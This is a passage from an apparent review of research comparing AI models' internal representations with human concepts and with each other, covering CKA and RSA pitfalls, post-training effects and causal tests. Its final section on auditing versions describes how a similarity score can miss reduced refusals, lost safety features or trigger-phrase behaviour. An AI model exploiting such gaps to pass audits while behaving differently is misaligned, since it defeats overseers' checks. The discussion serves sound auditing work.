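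In one task, each simulated person named a colour for the same word twice. If a person's two answers are closer to each other than to other people's answers, the population contains stable individual differences. Humans scored 15.82 on a measure of these differences, and every model scored lower. Preference training lowered the score by about another 0.5, a statistically reliable drop but a small one compared with the human score.

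The other task was to judge which of two animals, or two politicians, was more like a third. The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability that a population held more than one version of a concept. For people, it was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models fell well below these figures, and preference training lowered the probability by about 0.08. The models also didn't show the greater variety that people showed for politicians than for animals. There were exceptions among the Gemma models. The comparison is limited because personas are a crude substitute for individuals.

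These results are reasonably consistent. Post-training often leaves a model's average arrangement of everyday things as close to people's as before, or somewhat closer, but it tends to make the model worse at predicting how people's answers vary. Anyone who claims that a new version is "more human-like" should specify whether they mean the average arrangement or the variation in answers.

### Across generations of language models

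Binz and colleagues also compared successive generations of Qwen. The base models improved steadily at predicting human responses, but the gap between base and instruction-tuned versions widened, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The newer instruction-tuned models may still fit people as well as the older ones, or better, because they start from better base models.

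Comparisons with much older methods give mixed results. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, LLaMA3-70B predicted human similarity ratings better than BERT and several sets of fixed word vectors did. The older vectors mainly reflected whether two words were related. But FastText, one of those older sets, did notably well for its size when Studdiford and colleagues scored it on the THINGS objects. They also found that several open models agreed with people better than GPT-5.4, a closed model from OpenAI, despite scoring much lower on a standard reasoning benchmark. One closed model can't establish a trend, but the result shows that greater capability doesn't guarantee closer agreement.

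### Across generations of vision models

There is evidence that progress has reversed for vision models. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) plots networks' accuracy on ImageNet against how well they predict the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. The two rose together until accuracy reached about 70%, when the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in those responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks predicted the responses less well. In a second collection of several hundred networks, EVA-02, a 2023 model with better than human accuracy, did no better than a small network from 2019.

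In a third test, people marked the parts of a picture they thought mattered for recognising the object, and the researchers compared these marks with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Agreement again rose with accuracy up to a point, then fell. The more accurate networks relied more on backgrounds and watermarks.

This is substantial evidence that more accurate networks no longer have more human-like vision, but it isn't a direct test of categories. A network could use the watermark to recognise a fish and still place fish near other animals. The networks also come from many developers and differ in several ways, so the trend doesn't show what happens when one developer updates one model. Linsley and colleagues found no design choice that explained why some of the more accurate networks predicted the neurons better than others. The 2022 comparison of vision models found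 that size made little difference on odd-one-out choices.

The decline is also avoidable. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of pictures people had marked, the networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons better. Training with AligNet also brought models' similarity judgements closer to people's.

### Gains without a change in concepts

A new version can score higher for reasons unrelated to how it groups things. For example, a wider model can get a higher CKA score by chance, which calibration corrects. This can't have inflated Studdiford and colleagues' scores, because they reduced every model's answers to 30 dimensions. Wider models still agreed with people more, but they also tend to be larger and have more training data.

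The layer that best matches human categories can change, as it did during OLMo-7B's training. Measuring only the layer that was best at first could have made this change look like a loss, and measuring only the layer that was best at the end could have exaggerated the gain. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) reports that larger models agreed slightly less with human ratings of sentence pairs. It suggests that this may be because it measured only the final layer, while larger models may represent meaning more strongly in the middle layers.

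A score near the noise ceiling has little room to rise. In Aw and colleagues' study, some of the larger models gained little or nothing from instruction tuning, possibly for this reason. If the older version is already at the ceiling, a flat score doesn't show that training had no effect, and a small rise may just be a better fit to the noise in one set of human answers.

The hardest problem to rule out is leakage, where the human data end up in the model's training text. Rosch's typicality ratings, the standard word-pair ratings and the THINGS choices have all been public for years, and papers and websites discuss them. A newer model has had more chances to learn from them, so it could reproduce the published ratings of birds without having changed how it treats birds in general. Leakage is most likely to affect stated judgements, because the model can repeat an answer from that text, but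 it could also affect hidden states.

Researchers can estimate the effect of leakage by collecting new data. Suppose agreement rises from 0.60 to 0.70 on published items but from 0.60 to 0.62 on new items of the same kind, judged by similar people. Only the gain of 0.02 is good evidence of a general change, and the other 0.08 could be leakage. The new items should match the old ones in difficulty and familiarity, and researchers should keep the human answers private so they can reuse them with the next version.

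None of these studies tested the current flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The closest model tested was GPT-5.4, which has a single score based on its answers to questions about published items. Only the developers could run the full three-way comparison on the flagship models' hidden states, but outsiders could run it on the models' answers to new items while the old version remains available.

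## Why similar representations need not mean similar mechanisms

Two systems can have a high similarity score and still work differently, although people often take such a score as evidence that they work in the same way. The systems may arrange the items alike but represent different features, meaning properties of the items such as "has fur". Or they may represent the same features but use them differently to produce an answer. Two systems can also give identical answers from representations that look quite different.

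### Different features that produce the same matrix

According to Lampinen, Chan and Hermann's *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Marin Dujmović and colleagues showed in 2023 that representational similarity analysis (RSA) on a limited set of items can make systems that compute different functions look alike. This can happen when features are correlated across those items, as shape and texture are in ordinary photographs.

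Suppose system A detects only whether a thing has legs or wheels, and system B detects only whether its surface is fur or metal. Given ordinary pictures of dogs, cats, cars and trucks, both systems put a distance of 0 between two animals or two vehicles and 1 between an animal and a vehicle. Their RSA score is 1, although they detect different features. Now suppose the items are a dog, a metal statue of a dog, a toy car covered in fur, and an ordinary car. A puts the dog with the statue, while B puts it with the furry car, and the RSA score falls to -0.5.

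| Pair | Distance in A (legs or wheels) | Distance in B (fur or metal) |
|---|---|---|
| dog and statue | 0 | 1 |
| dog and furry car | 1 | 0 |
| dog and car | 1 | 1 |
| statue and furry car | 1 | 1 |
| statue and car | 1 | 0 |
| furry car and car | 0 | 1 |

The score drops to −0.5. Adding only a few odd items to an ordinary collection lowers it much less. With 45 furry animals, 45 metal vehicles, 5 metal statues of animals and 5 furry toy cars, A and B still correlate at 0.64.

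Similar inputs can also make untrained networks look alike. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a correction that removes the similarity already present in the input data. With this correction, the first layers of two image networks with random weights had a CKA score of 0.43 on 20 pictures, compared with 0.72 for a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. The correction can't be expected to separate legs from fur, because they occur together in the animals themselves, not only in the pixels.

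### How moving some of the items changes CKA

Low similarity scores can also mislead. Networks that represent rotated stimuli equally well can have different similarity matrices. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) show in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that even simpler changes can greatly lower centred kernel alignment (CKA).

Their main theorem starts with a centred set of vectors. A share ρ of the items stays where it is, and all the others move a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original set and the altered one approaches

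[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / average of ‖x‖²] × √D

where m is the average vector of the items that stayed, x stands for each item's original vector, and D is the effective dimension of the original set. The direction of the move isn't in the formula, so the items can move in a direction that the next layer ignores.

For example, suppose a layer has three units. For a dog, a cat, a car and a truck, the first unit represents kind with the values 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the second represents size with the values 1, −1, −1 and 1. The third is always 0. A second network is identical except that its third unit has the value c for the cat and the truck, perhaps because those two pictures have a dark background. If the next layer gives the third unit a weight of zero, both networks produce the same output. Yet their CKA is 0.82 when c is 2, 0.33 when c is 4 and 0.06 when c is 10. It approaches zero as c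 grows because the dog and the car, whose values are the same in both networks, average to zero on every unit.

With 10,001 items and an effective dimension of 100, moving just one item of average length far enough lowers CKA to about 0.001. Davari and colleagues also prove that two groups of items can move apart without changing the boundary or the margin between them. The same linear classifier would then separate them exactly as before, but CKA could fall sharply.

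Davari and colleagues also used optimisation to push the CKA of trained networks up or down with little effect on behaviour. These cases were constructed deliberately, so they don't show how often training produces them. But they also cite a natural case from other researchers, in which a few dominant images with similar characteristics produced high CKA between the later layers of large networks. A simple precaution is to recompute the score without the items that have the longest vectors.

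### The same function from different representations

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the relation between representation and function exactly for a very simple network. It has two layers and no nonlinear step, so its output for an input x is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

The hidden representation is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix T, replacing W₁ with TW₁ and W₂ with W₂T⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, but the inner product of two items' representations becomes hᵢᵀTᵀThⱼ instead of hᵢᵀhⱼ. The similarity matrix is guaranteed to stay the same only if T is a rotation or reflection.

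The invented models P and Q, which had a CKA of 0.02, can still give exactly the same output. P represents kind with values of ±10 and size with values of ±1, and Q does the reverse. The outputs match if the next layer divides kind by 10 in P and size by 10 in Q.

Conversely, two networks can have the same W₁, and so identical hidden representations, but different W₂, so that one network outputs kind and the other outputs size.

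Braun and colleagues describe every pair of weight matrices that solves a given task as well as possible. Without further constraints, the hidden layer can arrange the items in almost any way. In one demonstration, they chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy of categories.

The training data determine the similarity matrix only under stricter conditions, such as when the weights are as small as possible, or when the hidden activations and readout weights are jointly as small as possible. RSA reliably tracks function in these cases, but the two conditions can give different matrices for the same function. Fitted maps have the same problem, because how well one network's activations predicted another's depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed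 the same function.

If almost any arrangement will do, it may seem surprising that trained networks so often resemble each other. Braun and colleagues suggest that robustness to errors in the weights could be part of the reason. With suitably scaled random errors in both layers, the expected extra loss is proportional to

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X holds all the inputs. Large activations amplify errors in the readout weights, and large readout weights amplify errors in the first layer. Over the four animals and vehicles, the sum is 405 for both P and Q, but only 8 for a network that represents kind and size with values of about ±0.71 each. Random errors in the weights therefore favour one arrangement, apart from rotation. Noisy inputs and the need to generalise don't, because their effect depends only on the product W₂W₁.

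Nobody has a full solution of this kind for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues ran an experiment on one. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small random weights, and its hidden layer grouped the digits by class. They then changed the weights until the activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's label for any training image. A network's behaviour alone therefore can't rule out that its representations are arbitrary. The experiment doesn't show that real networks have arbitrary representations, since ordinary training grouped the digits by class.

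### Features that matter equally but take up unequal space

Lampinen and colleagues found a related problem in networks that nobody had altered. They trained small networks on 32 on-or-off inputs to give two answers. The easy answer was whether one particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four others were on. Both answers counted equally in the task, and the networks learned to give both perfectly on new data.

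In the layer just before the output, however, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two largest principal components of one network's activations, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but it needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it, probably because there are more ways to represent a hard feature. Features present in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

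This distorted representational similarity analysis (RSA), making two networks that had both learned odd-or-even features look less similar to each other than to networks that had learned only easy features. The results were much the same with Euclidean and cosine distance.

The bias towards easy features had exceptions. In ordinary convolutional networks trained to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object in an image, colour accounted for most variance and was the easiest feature to learn. In ResNets, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, shape accounted for most variance even though it was the hardest to learn. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that simple features always dominate. The experiments also used small networks on artificial tasks, so the size of the effect in a large language model is unknown.

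### Whether the layers that change most matter most

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether the layers that change most during fine-tuning are the ones that contain the new skill. They fine-tuned each of four language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

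The researchers measured how much each layer changed by comparing its attention patterns and representations before and after fine-tuning. They measured each layer's importance with edge attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if the signal on one internal connection came from a corrupted input instead. For a film review, for example, the corrupted input hides the word "tedious". They kept the 400 connections with the largest estimated effects and added up those estimates in each layer.

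The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which often weren't the layers that had changed most. Li and colleagues describe the relation between change and importance as weak. They checked the estimates by replacing the signals on the 400 connections, which lowered performance by 79% to 86%. Replacing the signals on 400 random connections also lowered performance, but by less (44% to 67%).

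A layer can do essential work for a new task without changing, because it learned that work in pretraining. The largest changes to representations were in roughly the last tenth of the layers, and some of these changes may only adapt the form of the answer. To find out which changes produced the new skill, researchers could restore the old weights one layer at a time and see when the skill disappears.

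### Brain-like attention heads and the heads that solve the task

An attention head is a part of a Transformer layer that draws information from particular earlier tokens. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) asked whether the heads whose representations most resemble human brain activity are also the ones a model needs for the same task. The study used EEG recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, not people's category judgements.

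Pinier and colleagues tested people and 17 language models on continuing a pattern. After "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", for example, the answer is "risk". People saw icons instead of words. The researchers averaged the EEG signals from the front of the head for each of eight patterns and made a matrix of the dissimilarities between them. They built the same kind of matrix for every attention head in the models, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and scored each head by its correlation with the human matrix.

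They also gave each head a causal score by copying its output from normal prompts into a prompt with a scrambled pattern and measuring how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The highest-scoring heads are called function-vector heads. A third score measured how consistently a head represented the abstract pattern across languages and formats. The EEG and causal scores were almost unrelated, with an average within-model correlation of 0.017.

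The researchers then removed heads in order of each score by setting their outputs to zero, and compared how much accuracy fell with how much it fell when they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Heads removed first | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of all heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| highest causal score | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| most consistent representation of the pattern | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
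| most similar to the EEG signals | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The result in the first row is partly due to the design, because those heads were chosen for their effect on the answer. Random removal is a fairer comparison for the EEG-like heads. Over the first 30% of heads removed, removing EEG-like heads did more damage than random removal in 15 of the 17 models. The EEG-like heads therefore contribute something, but a head's similarity to the brain signal is a poor guide to its importance.

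Some EEG-like heads attended mainly to the element that appears only once, such as "risk". Across all heads, those that attended most strongly to the unique element focused on much the same places where people looked. Yet removing these heads did less damage on average than removing random heads. In five of the eight patterns, the unique element is also the answer, so it isn't clear whether people looked at it because it was unusual or because they had solved the puzzle.

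Another group of heads attended to repeated elements. Removing 130 of them from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, even though a classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from the outputs of later heads. The model still represented the pattern but used it less effectively.

The human matrix has only 28 pairs of patterns and comes from one kind of brain signal, so a different recording might lead to different heads being selected. Removing a head may also have little effect because other heads can do the same job.

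Other evidence points in the opposite direction. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) fine-tuned models to make them worse at predicting brain scans. This didn't significantly harm their language modeling in a comparison on one dataset, but according to Pinier and colleagues, it did make them worse at other tasks. The results are compatible, since training that removes brain-like information from a whole model can also remove information needed for many tasks, even if the individual parts most like the brain don't contribute most to performance.

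### What a similarity score does support

These findings count against strong claims about mechanisms, which similarity scores were not designed to prove. A score measures how similarly two systems arrange a set of items, and the arrangement affects what a later layer can do with them.

If two centred representations have exactly the same inner products, one is a rotation of the other, so Y = XR. Any linear readout Xw then equals Y(Rᵀw), a readout of Y whose weights have the same overall size. So for the tested items, a linear readout can recover the same information from either system equally easily. When the match isn't exact, this holds only approximately, and the link between CKA and decodable information concerns the average over many possible readouts.

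Similarity scores can also predict behaviour. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) measured the CKA between language models' representations of Wikipedia text and compared it with how the models behaved together in games and creative tasks. Representational similarity mostly remained related to joint behaviour after controlling for how similarly the models behaved, although in one game only the difference in behaviour had a significant effect. This is evidence that CKA captures something relevant to behaviour, but a correlation across models doesn't identify a shared mechanism.

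Under Braun and colleagues' theory, a match between two networks' representations is better evidence that they perform the same function if there is good reason to think that training pushed both networks towards small weights. Researchers can also reduce the problem of co-varying features by choosing different items.

### Tests that support a stronger claim

The easiest test uses items in which the rival features are uncorrelated. To separate legs from fur, researchers need equal numbers of items with both features, only legs, only fur, and neither, as in the example with the statue and the toy car. They can then calculate one matrix from legs alone and another from fur alone, and check which better predicts the model's matrix. This shows which feature the model represents, but not whether it uses that feature. The test also works only for rival features that somebody has thought of.

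Ablation tests whether a model uses one of its parts by removing that part and measuring what the model can no longer do. It needs a control, because removing any large part of a model does damage. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) has a good design for questions about human likeness. It ranks attention heads in two lists, one by sensitivity to the content of reasoning problems and the other by sensitivity to their abstract form. It then removes increasing numbers of heads from each list and compares the results with those from removing five random sets of heads that are on neither list. It measures both the model's accuracy and its agreement with people, because a part may help a model get the right answer without making it reason more like a person, or may cause it to make the mistakes that people make.

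Setting an attention head's output to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs normally, so it is useful to check the result by replacing the output with its average or with its value for another input. If removing either of two parts alone has little effect but removing both has a large effect, they were probably doing the same job.

Steering changes a feature instead of removing it. Lampinen and colleagues averaged a network's activations with a feature present, subtracted the average with it absent, and added or subtracted multiples of the difference. They could reverse the network's answer about the easy feature for every item without changing its answer about the hard one. They could also reverse the hard answer without changing the easy one, except when the changes were extremely large. The hard feature had less variance, but reversing its answer took a smaller change, so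 the network was still fully using it. Steering shows that a direction can control an answer, but researchers should keep the change close to the natural difference between items, because a large enough change can alter almost anything.

Stitching the early layers of one model to the later layers of another tests whether the first model supplies information that the second can use. A flexible map between them may do much of the processing itself, so researchers should keep the map simple and compare the result with a stitch from an untrained model. A successful stitch doesn't show that two representations have similar distances, since a simple map would join P and Q perfectly although their distances are very different. It also doesn't show that the early layers of the two models obtained their information in the same way, because one could recognise dogs by their shape and the other by their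 fur.

### What an unchanged score means in an audit

Suppose an auditor compares two versions of a chat model on 1,000 prompts and finds a CKA of 0.999 at the middle layer. This is good evidence that the layer's main arrangement of those prompts hasn't changed, particularly if versions that differ only in their random seed get about the same score. But for several reasons, the score doesn't show that the new version behaves like the old one.

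The later layers may have changed. The middle layer might separate dangerous requests from safe ones exactly as before, while a later layer no longer uses the distinction to determine whether the model refuses. A feature with little variance may also have disappeared without affecting the score, as in the earlier example of a lost safety feature. Features for dangerous requests may have little variance because such requests are rare in ordinary text.

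Two versions can have a perfect similarity score and still behave differently. If the new version reverses the sign of the unit for kind in P, every distance stays the same and CKA is exactly 1, but an unchanged next layer will now classify a dog as a vehicle. If the new version was made by training the old one further, the auditor can catch this by subtracting the two versions' activations unit by unit.

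The 1,000 prompts are also only a sample. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that two representations can have identical similarity matrices on a finite set of items and still differ on others. A new version that behaves differently only when a prompt contains a particular phrase could pass the audit if none of the 1,000 prompts contains it.

A lower similarity score doesn't prove there is a problem, because it may come from a few extreme prompts or from a change that the next layer cancels out.

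The auditor therefore needs to test behaviour directly, and can use the representations to locate the source of a difference. If the versions share the same units, the auditor can feed the old version's activations at one layer directly into the later layers of the new version, without training a map between them. Suppose the old version refuses 95% of a set of dangerous requests and the new one refuses 70%. If the combined model refuses 93%, most of the change happened before that layer. If it refuses 72%, most of the change happened after that layer, and the two versions' representations there could still have a similarity score close to 1.
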